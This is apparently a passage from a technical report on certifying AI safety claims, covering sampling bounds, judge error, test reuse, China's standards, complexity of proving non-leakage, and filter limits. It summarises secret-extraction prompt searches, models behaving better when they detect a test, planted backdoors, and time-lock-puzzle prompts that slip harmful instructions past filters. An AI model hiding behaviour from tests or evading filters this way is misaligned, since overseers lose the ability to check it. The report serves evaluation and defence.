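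The identity claim doesn't require insight into the model either, although it may require access to it. Whoever computes a digital fingerprint of the weights must have the file but doesn't need to understand its contents. Konrad and colleagues are therefore right that transparency is unnecessary here, but this isn't a reason to deny auditors access to the files.

Neither paper helps much in establishing what data a system was trained on. The before-and-after comparison that Seth and Sankarapu propose could suggest that safety training produced a behaviour, but it would not show whether customers' tax returns were in the training data. Independent review of the company's records, which Konrad and colleagues list as a source of evidence, comes closer to showing this.

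Seth and Sankarapu are right that a clean test record is not enough to support a claim about every permitted input, but their remedy is not enough either. A probe that tracks lawfulness on 10,000 requests may fail on the next one, just as the assistant may. The claim needs a proof that covers every permitted input. Konrad and colleagues provide for formal checks of that sort, but these hold only within a precisely specified system, and "lawful" is far from precisely specified.

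Seth and Sankarapu are right about the remaining claim, the one about mechanism, as the lookup table shows. Before paying for internal evidence, the tax authority should decide whether it wants this claim on the certificate. If its aim is that fewer people obtain fake invoices, a low failure rate serves that aim whatever produces it. If it plans to keep relying on the assistant after the next budget, when the law and the frauds will have changed, it has a reason to find out what the refusals depend on.

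## Estimating by sampling how often the condition is broken

To support the claim that the assistant answers fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the unlawful requests users send, a certifier can test a random sample and calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the population, for instance every unlawful request that users typed in English last tax season.
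2. Draw requests from it at random, so that each has the same chance of selection.
3. Run the released version of the assistant once on each request, changing nothing in between.
4. Have the judge rule on each reply.
5. Count the failures and calculate an upper confidence bound.

Running each request only once keeps the arithmetic simple, because every trial then has the same chance *p* of failing. This chance, the failure rate, is an average over the requests and over the randomness in the assistant's replies.

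### From a count of failures to a bound

Suppose the certifier tests *n* requests and sees no failures. One trial passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She rules out every value of *p* that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 3,000 requests without a failure, the bound is 0.0998%, just under the 0.1% needed for the claim of 1 in 1,000.

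If there are failures, she can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the same reasoning. With *k* failures, the bound is the value of *p* at which a result as good as hers, or better, would have had a 5% chance:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* trials fail. Software can compute the bound directly because it is a quantile of the beta distribution, and *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) writes it in that form. Four failures in 3,000 trials give a bound of 0.305%, which the certifier should round up to 0.31% to keep it valid.

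The assistant failed on 0.13% of the sample, but the certificate should use the 0.31% figure. If users send a million unlawful requests, four failures in the sample are compatible with about 3,100 unlawful answers, although the best single estimate is about 1,300.

The table gives the number of trials needed to certify various limits at 95% confidence.

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
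|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

People can't feasibly judge enough replies for the last row. At two minutes each, judging three million replies would take 100,000 hours, or more than fifty years of work for one lawyer. Even then, the certificate would cover only how often the system breaks the condition, and a claim about every permitted input would need other methods.

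The 95% means that if certifiers used this procedure on many systems, no more than 5% of their bounds would fall below the true rate. The probability that this assistant's rate is below the bound also depends on what the certifier knew before the test, so it need not be 95%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how far a clean test should move such prior beliefs by comparing a given failure rate with a rate half as high. A clean run of 3,000 is about 4.5 times as likely if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 as if it is 1 in 1,000. A certifier who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 18%.

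Kaur also compared eight published test suites with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 questions needed to support a limit of 1 in 100, but the largest has 2,100, too few to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 requests would get through AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure 59% of the time. Kaur advises reporting the bound that a clean run supports, which for AdvBench is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

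### A population unlike real use

The bound holds for the population the certifier sampled. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the test to real use, a clean test places no limit on failures in use. Suppose the assistant fails only on scanned receipts. If the test contains hardly any receipts and users send little else, the assistant will fail often in use despite an excellent test result.

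Kaur compared AdvBench and another test suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries to see how far published tests are from ordinary use. On a measure of shared distinctive words, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. Kaur had no large public collection of real attacks to use for comparison, so this doesn't show that the test prompts are unlike real attacks.

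The tax company's logs help, but somebody still has to find the unlawful requests in them. If one request in 200 is unlawful, that means reading about 600,000 to collect 3,000. A keyword filter would shorten the work, but it would discard unlawful requests that are innocently worded, and the assistant is probably most likely to answer those. The certifier can check for discarded unlawful requests by having lawyers read a random sample of what the filter rejected.

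She should also break the results down by the kinds of request that matter. If 150 of the 3,000 requests are in Spanish and none fails, the bound for Spanish requests is about 2%. *RubricWorld* (2026), a method for improving automatic graders, has a sensible rule of marking a claim "unsupported" if the sample is too small to support it even with no failures. To claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 for Spanish, she would need at least 2,995 Spanish requests.

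Two problems remain even with a perfect sample of last season's requests. Fraudsters change their methods, and some models behave better when they detect a test.

### Prompts that fail together

The formulas assume independent trials, but people who write test prompts often paraphrase a few templates. If the assistant mishandles one paraphrase, it will probably mishandle the others. Ten paraphrases of one request therefore provide less evidence than ten separate requests.

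Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. If 3,000 prompts come from 300 templates, with ten versions of each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The prompts are then worth about 1,580 independent ones, so a clean run gives a bound of about 0.19%, nearly double the original figure. In the worst case, where all ten versions always pass or fail together, the certifier has only 300 independent trials and a bound of 1%.

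These figures are rough. Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound alongside one from a model that represents the clustering directly. When there are failures, the clustering is visible because they come from a handful of templates. When there are none, every result is the same, so the certifier can't see the clustering or estimate ρ. Drawing one prompt from each template is safer because it avoids the need for a correction.

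Repeated runs of the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that on 4 of 328 test prompts the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful, so readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

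### A judge that misses failures

Let *t* be the share of real failures that the judge catches and *f* the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is *p*, the judge flags a share

*r* = *f* + (*t* − *f*) · *p*

of all replies. Solving for *p* gives (*r* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*), a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that act as judges.

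If the tax assistant's judge raises no false alarms but catches only 90% of failures, the correction divides the bound by 0.9. Four detected failures in 3,000 then imply a failure rate of up to 0.34% instead of 0.31%.

That calculation treats the judge's 90% catch rate as exact, but it has to be estimated from a sample. If lawyers collect 50 known failures and the judge catches 45, its true catch rate could be as low as 78%. To keep an overall confidence of 95%, the certifier can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the catch rate and 2.5% for the count of failures. Her bound on the failure rate is then 0.44%.

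False alarms are the bigger problem when failures are rare. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human rulings to estimate *t* and *f*, then sets a limit on how many replies the judge may flag in a much larger set before the model fails. The limit allows for the uncertainty in both estimates, so an unsafe model passes no more often than the chosen error rate permits.

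Suppose a judge catches 45 of 50 failures, wrongly flags 5 of 1,000 good replies, and then rules on 10,000 new ones. Under the formula of Feng and colleagues, the certifier can certify a failure rate below 0.1% only if the judge flags less than about 0.2% of the new replies. But the judge would wrongly flag about 0.5% of a flawless assistant's replies, so even that assistant would almost certainly fail. The certifier should instead have a lawyer reread every flagged reply. In a sample of 3,000, the lawyer would probably reread fewer than 20, and the only errors left to correct would be the failures the judge missed.

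The 50 known failures can come from a different source than the test sample, which helps because a random sample would contain hardly any failures. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the two sets contain different proportions of failures. It assumes that the judge catches failures equally well in both sets. If the lawyers collected blatant failures and the assistant's own are subtle, the catch rate measured on the lawyers' examples will be too high.

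A judge that runs on the same model as the assistant may also share its blind spots. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of AI agents in which one handed work to the other. When the two were copies of one model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either did. Neither agent was a judge, but the result suggests that the certifier should not multiply the assistant's failure rate by the judge's miss rate as though the two were independent. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between the agents' failures, so the certifier could use a different model for her judge.

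### Stopping when the result looks good

The certifier planned 2,995 trials and has seen one failure, so the assistant hasn't passed. The company asks her to continue to 4,742 trials, because the assistant would pass with one failure in 4,742. If there is a second failure, the company suggests continuing to 6,294, where two are allowed.

Each of these tests is valid if she chooses it beforehand, with a 5% chance of certifying an assistant whose true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. But extending the test gives that assistant three chances to pass, which raises the probability to 9.4%. With unlimited extensions, it would eventually reach 100%. The final count doesn't show whether she extended the test, so a reader has to compare the number of trials with a plan that the certifier registered in advance.

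*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying software that controls simulated robots, recommends adding trials only while certification still looks feasible. This is harmless if the certifier stops early only to give up, but she needs a different test if she may also stop early to certify.

In one such test, the certifier starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000. The odds are set so that, if the hypothesis is true, she cannot expect to make money, however she decides when to stop. Statisticians call her running total an e-process. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check the total after every trial and certify the assistant as soon as the total reaches 20.

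For example, she could bet that the true rate is closer to 1 in 5,000. Each pass then multiplies her total by 0.9998/0.999, a gain of about 0.08%, and each failure divides it by 5. Her total reaches 20 after 3,743 trials if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 2,010 trials. A run without failures takes about a quarter more trials than the fixed test, but she can continue after a failure. In simulations of a test of this type, Bhardwaj and colleagues found a false-certification rate of at most 4.71%, against a target of 5%.

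Some methods that allow continuous checking are poorly suited to rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for a margin of error that holds at every sample size at once. At 3,000 trials and 95% confidence, the margin is about 3.2 percentage points even with no failures, which is too wide to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The formula doesn't account for the fact that a rate near zero varies much less from sample to sample than a rate near one half.

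Testers also often choose each question based on the previous answer, looking for weak spots. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that this kind of search cannot estimate an average failure rate, because it deliberately oversamples hard cases. They use e-processes to test two other claims. The first is that every sufficiently large group of inputs meets a minimum standard, and the second is that this auditor's strategy will find a group that doesn't. Rejecting the second claim means that the system has passed this particular audit, which is evidence about the whole system only if the auditor would have found a weak group if one existed. Their method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.

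### Test questions used twice

Suppose the company tries 20 versions of its instructions on the same 3,000 requests and submits the one that passes. If each version really fails once in 1,000 and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Versions of one assistant will have related results, which lowers the figure, but it will still exceed the 5% chance for a single version. Test questions that get into the training data also make a false pass more likely, and more directly. In both cases, the assistant does noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind.

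The best remedy is to draw the questions after the developer has finalized the system. *CELEUS* (2026), another method based on e-processes, also assumes this order. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* uses three separate sets of data: one for writing candidate prompts, one for selection and certification, and one for the final evaluation. *Powering LLM Regulation through Data* (Pasfield, 2025) proposes that certifiers publish sample questions so companies know what to expect, but keep the real test hidden and continually renew it.

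If the company must choose among 20 versions using the same test set, the certifier can divide the permitted 5% error by 20 and apply the stricter standard to each version. A clean run then has to be 5,989 requests long, about twice the length needed for a single version.

### China's pass marks

China already has rules that rely on sampling. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, sets out the assessment providers should make when they file a public service with the authorities. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China (2025) followed it with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect in November 2025. Both texts use the same figures for the tests in the table, and the last column adds Clopper–Pearson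 bounds to those figures.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest random sample | Pass mark | 95% upper bound after a bare pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of replies contain none of 31 listed risks | 11.7% contain one |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 7.6% answered |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 7.6% refused |

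The 31 risks range from inciting subversion of state power to infringing copyright. The last test requires a service to answer certain questions, including some about China's political system, beliefs and history, so a model that avoids every sensitive subject would fail.

A bare pass on the second test means 15 wrong answers in 300. At that rate, a million such questions would produce 50,000 wrong answers, and the upper bound is 76,000, compared with 3,100 for the tax assistant with its four failures. The bank is a collection of test questions, not a sample of what users ask, so the comparison is a little unfair and the percentages don't show how often the service fails in use. For the bank alone, the bounds are somewhat too high, because the test uses 300 of its 500 questions, which is more than half.

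The pass mark applies to the sample, with no allowance for chance. A service that produces unsafe content on 11% of such questions would still pass the first test about one time in six. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, a provider would need 84 or fewer unsafe replies in 1,000, instead of the permitted 100.

A service can also pass overall while failing completely on a particular risk. The texts set a minimum of 50 questions for each of the 17 risks they class as most important. Fifty questions are 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank, so a service could fail every question on three of those risks and still score about 92%.

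Both texts assess the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a service with good output filters may do better in use than in the test. They require people to judge one sample of at least 1,000 and also permit or require checks by keyword or classifier. The classifier must cover all 31 risks, but neither text sets a maximum error rate for it.

Under the national standard, providers should update their banks of test questions at least once a month, which helps against reuse. But they are also advised to optimise the model on a bank and then test it again, with no requirement that the second test use different questions. The 2024 text allows the provider to carry out the whole assessment itself, in which case at least three responsible people must sign the report.

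### Letting the developer do most of the work

Rates that are not close to zero take far more work to measure precisely. If the assistant answers about 90% of lawful requests, the certifier needs about 2,400 rulings to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. She needs about 240,000 to estimate it to within a tenth of a point, because sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. In general, the number of rulings needed to detect an error of size *g* in a claimed rate is proportional to 1/*g*².

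Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, published a way in September to pass most of this work to the developer without having to trust it. The simplest version goes as follows:

1. The developer fixes the model and claims a rate.
2. The auditor draws about 1/*g*² inputs at random and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer runs the model on all of them, judges the replies and returns every verdict.
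4. The auditor checks that the verdicts average out close to the claimed rate. She then picks about 1/*g* of the inputs at random, runs and judges them herself, and rejects the claim if any of her verdicts differs.

A sample of that size will probably show a rate close to the true one. If the claim is wrong by more than *g*, the developer must falsify a share of the verdicts comparable to *g* to make the average match the claim. The rule of three then helps the auditor, because if 1% of the verdicts are false, 299 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A more elaborate version reduces the data that the two sides exchange while keeping the work for each at the same order. Couteau and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this type can reduce the auditor's evaluations below the order of 1/*g*.

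Because of this limit, the method would be of little use for testing the claim that the assistant answers fewer than 1 in 1,000 unlawful requests. With *g* at 0.001, the auditor would have to make thousands of checks, and she could establish the claim without the developer by running 2,995 trials of her own without a violation. The method would be much more useful for the claim about lawful requests, where it could replace 240,000 rulings with several thousand.

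How much work the auditor has to do depends on where the inputs come from. If she wants real requests, she still has to collect all 1/*g*² of them herself, although she judges only a few. If a public program generates artificial requests instead, she and the developer can both produce the same set from a short random number, such as the result of a lottery drawn after the developer has fixed the model. Any number of auditors can then check the developer's verdicts on that set. But the result applies to real users only if the artificial requests resemble theirs, which the protocol doesn't establish.

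If the developer's lawyers and the auditor's lawyers can honestly disagree about a reply, the auditor can no longer reject a claim because of a single difference. Couteau and colleagues have a version of the method that allows for this, but *g* must be more than twice the average disagreement. If the lawyers disagree about 2% of replies, the auditor can't detect errors of less than 4 percentage points. The guarantee also fails if the developer can change the model after seeing the inputs, so the auditor should obtain a digital fingerprint of the weights before sending the inputs.

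## Claims that the condition holds for every permitted input

A low failure rate may not satisfy the tax authority. If a fraudster finds one wording that reliably produces fake invoices, others will copy it, and last season's failure rate will be a poor predictor of the next season's. The authority may therefore want the stronger claim that no permitted input makes the assistant answer an unlawful request.

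A single failure refutes the claim that a condition holds for every permitted input, but a search that finds no failure covers only the inputs it tried. Suppose there are *N* permitted inputs, the system always gives the same reply to the same input, and a certifier with black-box access has tried all but one input without a failure. A system that fails only on the remaining input would have given her the same replies. Feng and Stiller (2026) use this argument in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* to prove that a black-box auditor who must never be wrong has to try all *N* inputs before declaring a system safe.

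Testing every permitted input is feasible for a form with ten tick-boxes, which has 1,024 possible states, but not for free text. For free text, the certifier needs either a proof based on the model's full description or a system whose design makes a proof easy.

### The leak probability

Feng and Stiller study models that should keep a secret. They fix the vocabulary, the maximum length of a prompt and the rule for choosing tokens. A judge *J* returns 1 if a reply discloses the secret and 0 if it does not. All the model's random choices come from a tape *r*, a string of *m* random bits, so the prompt *p* and the tape together determine the reply *M*(*p*; *r*). The leak probability of a prompt is

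*q*(*p*) = Pr[ *J*(*M*(*p*; *r*)) = 1 ]

which is the share of the 2ᵐ possible tapes on which the reply leaks. To certify the model at a threshold τ is to establish that

*q*(*p*) ≤ τ for every permitted prompt *p*.

For the tax assistant, one could limit the permitted prompts to unlawful requests and have the judge flag any reply that is not a refusal. This would require a program that recognises unlawful requests, which nobody has. The results below therefore describe how hard the certifier's job would be even if lawyers had settled every definition.

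A failure rate is an average over prompts, whereas τ limits the leak probability on the worst prompt. If an assistant always answers one particular unlawful request and always refuses 999 others, its failure rate over the 1,000 requests is 0.1%, but its highest leak probability is 100%.

The strictest threshold is τ = 0, where a single witness refutes the claim. This is too strict for a model that samples its words in the ordinary way, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Any reply, including a fake invoice, can therefore follow any prompt, however rarely. To have a chance of certifying τ = 0, the company must make the software always take the highest-scoring token, exclude unlikely tokens, or block bad replies after they are generated. If τ is positive, a single leak does not refute the claim. For example, a fake invoice that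 appears on one tape in a million is compatible with a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

### How hard it is to certify that no prompt leaks

An earlier argument suggested that such certificates were impossible in principle. In *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argued that no algorithm can decide in general whether a text's meaning makes it permissible, because the text may describe a program. They relied on Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited inputs and memory. A certifier could therefore, in principle, test every case.

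Whether she can do much better than that is a question for complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. Feng and Stiller prove that deciding whether a model can leak is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A proposed leak can be checked quickly by running the model on the given prompt and tape. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a quick method for solving any one of them would yield a quick method for every problem in NP.

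The proof turns a logic puzzle into a model. Suppose a tax form has 300 tick-boxes and a long list of rules such as "box 12 is ticked, or box 40 is blank, or box 203 is ticked". The puzzle is to decide whether any way of filling in the form satisfies all the rules, which is a well-known NP-complete problem. A small network, with one unit for each rule and another to combine them, can read a completed form and print the secret only if the form satisfies every rule. Anyone who could quickly tell whether this network ever prints the secret could also quickly solve the puzzle, despite its 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) candidate forms.

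Certifying that the model never leaks is co-NP-complete. In the puzzle, the certifier has to show that no way of filling in the form works. A single input that causes a leak proves that the model can leak, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove in general that a model never leaks. If every safe model had a short certificate that others could check quickly, NP and co-NP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. So even a certifier who has done all the work may have no short proof to give the tax authority.

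A positive threshold makes exact certification harder still, because the certifier must determine what share of the tapes leak for each prompt. Even for one prompt, deciding whether that share exceeds a fixed fraction such as one half is complete for the class PP, which includes all of NP. Certifying the threshold for every prompt is complete for the class co-NPᴾᴾ. Roughly, this means that a certifier who could get instant answers to all her counting questions would still face a problem of the co-NP kind.

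The counting is easier if she can accept an approximate answer. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and either some prompt leaks more than 15% of the time or every prompt leaks at most 5% of the time. Someone still has to find a suspect prompt, but 400 runs of it are then enough to tell the two cases apart with an error probability of at most 14%, and more runs reduce that probability.

The complexity of exact certification also drops back to co-NP when the model's only random choice is one final draw from a table of probabilities it has already computed. This does not apply to a model that generates reasoning before its decision, because each sampled word affects the words that follow.

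If the company wants to repair the assistant, it faces an even harder problem than the certifier. It has to find a change, such as a new sentence in the instructions, that stops every leak and preserves a list of required good answers. To confirm that any one change works, it has to solve the certifier's problem.

### Models that are easy to certify

These are worst-case results. If the usual conjectures of complexity theory hold, no quick method works for every model, but a particular model may still be easy to certify, such as one that ignores its prompt and always refuses.

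Feng and Stiller also describe a less trivial family. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, takes weighted averages. Consider a model with a single attention head, meaning one such averaging unit, that uses no randomness and chooses between two answers. Its choice depends on the sign of

β + *A*/*B*

where *A* is a sum with one contribution from each token, *B* is the sum of the tokens' weights, and β is a constant. The weights are positive, so multiplying by *B* does not change the sign, and the result is *A* + β*B*. This is a plain sum with one term per token. The certifier can therefore construct the most dangerous prompt by choosing the most dangerous token at each position separately. If that prompt does not leak, no prompt does. For prompts of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, she needs about 10⁸ small calculations instead of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰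 runs.

The method still works if earlier layers mix information from a few neighbouring tokens into each token, but the certifier must then consider every combination of tokens within that window. This is manageable for a small vocabulary and a window that grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a window of three tokens has 10¹⁵ possible combinations.

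A second layer of attention across the whole prompt makes the problem co-NP-complete again. So does a second head in the same layer, if the certifier needs an exact answer. Large commercial models have dozens of layers with many heads in each, so this method is very unlikely to certify the tax assistant. A developer can also deliberately plant some behaviours that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test will find.

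### An experiment with every answer known

To measure how much a limited search misses, Feng and Stiller built a case small enough to check completely. They trained versions of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to memorise fictitious 16-character secrets and then to refuse to reveal them. Six versions with eight secrets each gave 48 secret-model pairs. Each prompt combined a framing, a request, a form for the answer and some surrounding circumstances, with eight options for each, giving 8⁴ = 4,096 prompts per pair. They ran all of them, with the software always choosing the highest-scoring token. In 30 of the 48 pairs, at least one prompt extracted the secret.

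An auditor who ran only 256 of the 4,096 prompts, chosen at random, would miss every leak in an expected 41.06% of those 30 pairs, or about 12 of them. If *w* of the *N* prompts leak and she runs *B* of them, her chance of missing them all is

C(*N* − *w*, *B*) / C(*N*, *B*)

where C(*N*, *B*) is the number of ways to choose *B* prompts from *N*. If only one prompt leaks, the formula reduces to

1 − *B*/*N* = 1 − 256/4,096 = 93.75%

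because she has run one-sixteenth of the prompts and the leaking one is equally likely to be anywhere. Four of the 30 pairs had just one leaking prompt. To have a 95% chance of catching it, she would have to run 3,892 prompts, which is nearly all of them. Another pair had 722 leaking prompts, and almost any sample would expose it.

Choosing the prompts more cleverly did not solve this problem. One rule that Feng and Stiller tried favours prompts that share features with those that have already leaked. With 256 prompts per pair, it typically found 27.55% of the leaking prompts, compared with 6.25% for random choice. Yet it typically missed 43.33% of the leaking pairs, slightly more than random choice would, because it can guide the search only after a first leak has been found. Finding dozens of witnesses against one model therefore does not show that the same method would find the only witness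 against another.

Feng and Stiller also ran an automated search that wrote its own prompts and received a score for how much of the secret each reply contained. They could compare its results with the complete check for 30 secrets. The search failed to extract 15 of them within 256 attempts, but ten of those 15 leaked in the complete check.

Even the complete check gave different results depending on how the prompts were batched. When Feng and Stiller processed the prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time, 31 pairs leaked instead of 30. The extra pair leaked on only one prompt, which did not leak when the model processed it alone. Repeating the single-prompt run in the same order reproduced every reply, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. Of the 2,658 cases that leaked under at least one of the two methods, 342 leaked under only one. A certificate based on a complete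 check should therefore specify the batching as well as the prompts.

The pair that changed also leaked in the automated search, which used other prompts and a different way of running the model. A certificate based on the single-prompt run would have been true for that run's 4,096 prompts, but the secret could still leak.

### Bounding the chance of each off-topic reply

Instead of analysing a finished model, a developer can add a component whose effect is easy to prove. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this for claims about the topic of a reply. Their method, VALID, uses two models. The capable general model *L* reads the user's prompt *x* and proposes a reply *y*. The guide *G* is a smaller model that the developer trains only on text about the permitted topic, and it never sees the prompt. For a reply of *n* tokens, the software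 compares the probabilities that the two models assign to it, and releases the reply only if

log₂( *L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*) ) ≤ *kn*

where the developer chooses *k*. Otherwise *L* tries again, up to *T* times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

The guarantee follows almost at once. The system can release *y* only if *L*(*y* | *x*) is at most 2ᵏⁿ · *G*(*y*), and *L* has at most *T* chances to propose it. So, for every prompt *x*,

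Pr(the system outputs *y*, given *x*) ≤ *T* · 2ᵏⁿ · *G*(*y*)

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no wording of it can raise the bound on a given reply.

Suppose *k* is 3 and *T* is 1, which allows a factor of 8 per token. If the guide assigns a 20-token reply about car repairs an average probability of 0.01 per token (the geometric mean), the bound is (8 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²². If a reply about tax deductions, the permitted topic, averages 0.2 per token, the bound is above 1 and doesn't restrict the reply, as the developer wants.

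Emde and colleagues tested VALID with Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions as the permitted topics. They set *k* so that the software wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts. In all three cases, 95% of the off-topic test texts then had bounds below 10⁻¹⁰.

With tighter bounds, the system rejects more good answers. In the medical case, a bound of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic reply in the test set meant rejecting 15% of the on-topic ones. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of biomedical research questions, the score fell from 73.4% without VALID to 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. The developer also has to train the guide and run it on every proposed reply, and may have to generate several replies per request. But the guide can be small: in the medical test, it had 184 million parameters, while the main model had 8 billion.

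The theorem bounds the probability of each reply separately, so it may not limit the total probability of an off-topic reply, since the same advice can be worded in countless ways. If 10¹² off-topic replies each have a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to 100, which places no limit on the chance that one of them will appear. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that summing over all forbidden replies is intractable. Their "domain certificate" is the largest bound on any single forbidden reply, which they check in practice on a finite set of examples. They suggest that a service with ten requests a second, whose owner can tolerate one off-topic reply from such a set per year, should aim for a bound of about 10⁻⁹. That is reasonable for a single reply, but for a set of 1,000 replies the bound would have to be 1,000 times smaller to guarantee the same yearly rate.

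VALID also certifies the wrong property for the tax assistant. In Emde and colleagues' example, a user asks a health chatbot for help with tax fraud. That request is off topic for the chatbot, but it wouldn't be for a tax assistant. A fake invoice uses the same words as a real one, so a guide trained on tax documents would probably give both about the same probability. Emde and colleagues also expect that the guide usually can't separate similar sentences with opposite meanings.

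The guide also judges the reply without the question. In the paper's example, a tax chatbot could correctly answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due, and VALID might accept the same reply when someone asks how often to shower. The method could support a useful certificate that the assistant talks only about tax, but the authority asked about lawfulness.

### Reachability certificates

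Control engineers ask which states a machine can reach through permitted commands. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) apply this question to conversations with generative models. Here, the outcome is a measurable feature of the reply, such as its formality. The reachable set contains every value of that feature that user messages can produce within a given number of turns.

The estimation method comes from *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for testing how far users can control a model. The certifier divides the range of the feature into *Q* cells, runs *J* randomly generated conversations and marks each cell that at least one of them reaches. She needs

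*J* ≥ max( *Q*, log(δ/*Q*) / log(1 − ε) )

where δ is the permitted chance of error and ε is the precision. With 10 cells, a δ of 5% and an ε of 1%, this comes to 528 conversations.

Amo Alonso and Pavone tested whether a user could adjust the formality of replies from Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, by giving corrections over five turns. They looked for levels of formality that a user could reach from at least 90% of starting prompts. At 95% confidence, those levels covered barely half the range.

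A marked cell is solid evidence because a conversation reached it, but an unmarked cell is weaker evidence. The formula ensures only that the certifier has probably visited every cell that her random conversations reach with probability ε or more. If one conversation in 10,000 produces a fake invoice, 528 conversations have about a 5% chance of producing one.

Amo Alonso and Pavone go further, describing the unmarked region as provably out of reach for every admissible sequence of messages and writing that such certificates do not depend on any particular distribution of prompts. But *GenCtrl* defines the procedure with probability distributions for the starting states and the inputs, and an attacker need not draw messages from those distributions. A reachability certificate for the claim that nobody can obtain a fake invoice is therefore a sampling result, with the same limits as an upper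 confidence bound. It seems better suited to the other half of the tax assistant's condition, that users with lawful questions can get an answer from a wide range of starting points.

### What filters can and cannot guarantee

The certifier could also certify a filter around the model instead of the model itself. Feng and Stiller note that if a program can decide whether any given reply breaks the condition, a filter that replaces every reply that does with a refusal guarantees that the condition holds for every permitted input. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that in some settings no efficient filter is good enough.

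Their first theorem concerns filters that check prompts before the model receives them. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, which looks like a string of random digits. The attacker then writes an innocent-looking question, using the digits to make the choices of wording that an ordinary user would make at random. A model with enough computing time can recover the digits from the wording, solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter with much less computing time than the model cannot solve the puzzle or even distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

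The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is significantly faster than the model, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle. The speed assumption is realistic, since companies usually keep filters small to save time and money. Ball and colleagues mention Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. The theorem would not apply to a company that used as much computation for the filter as for the model.

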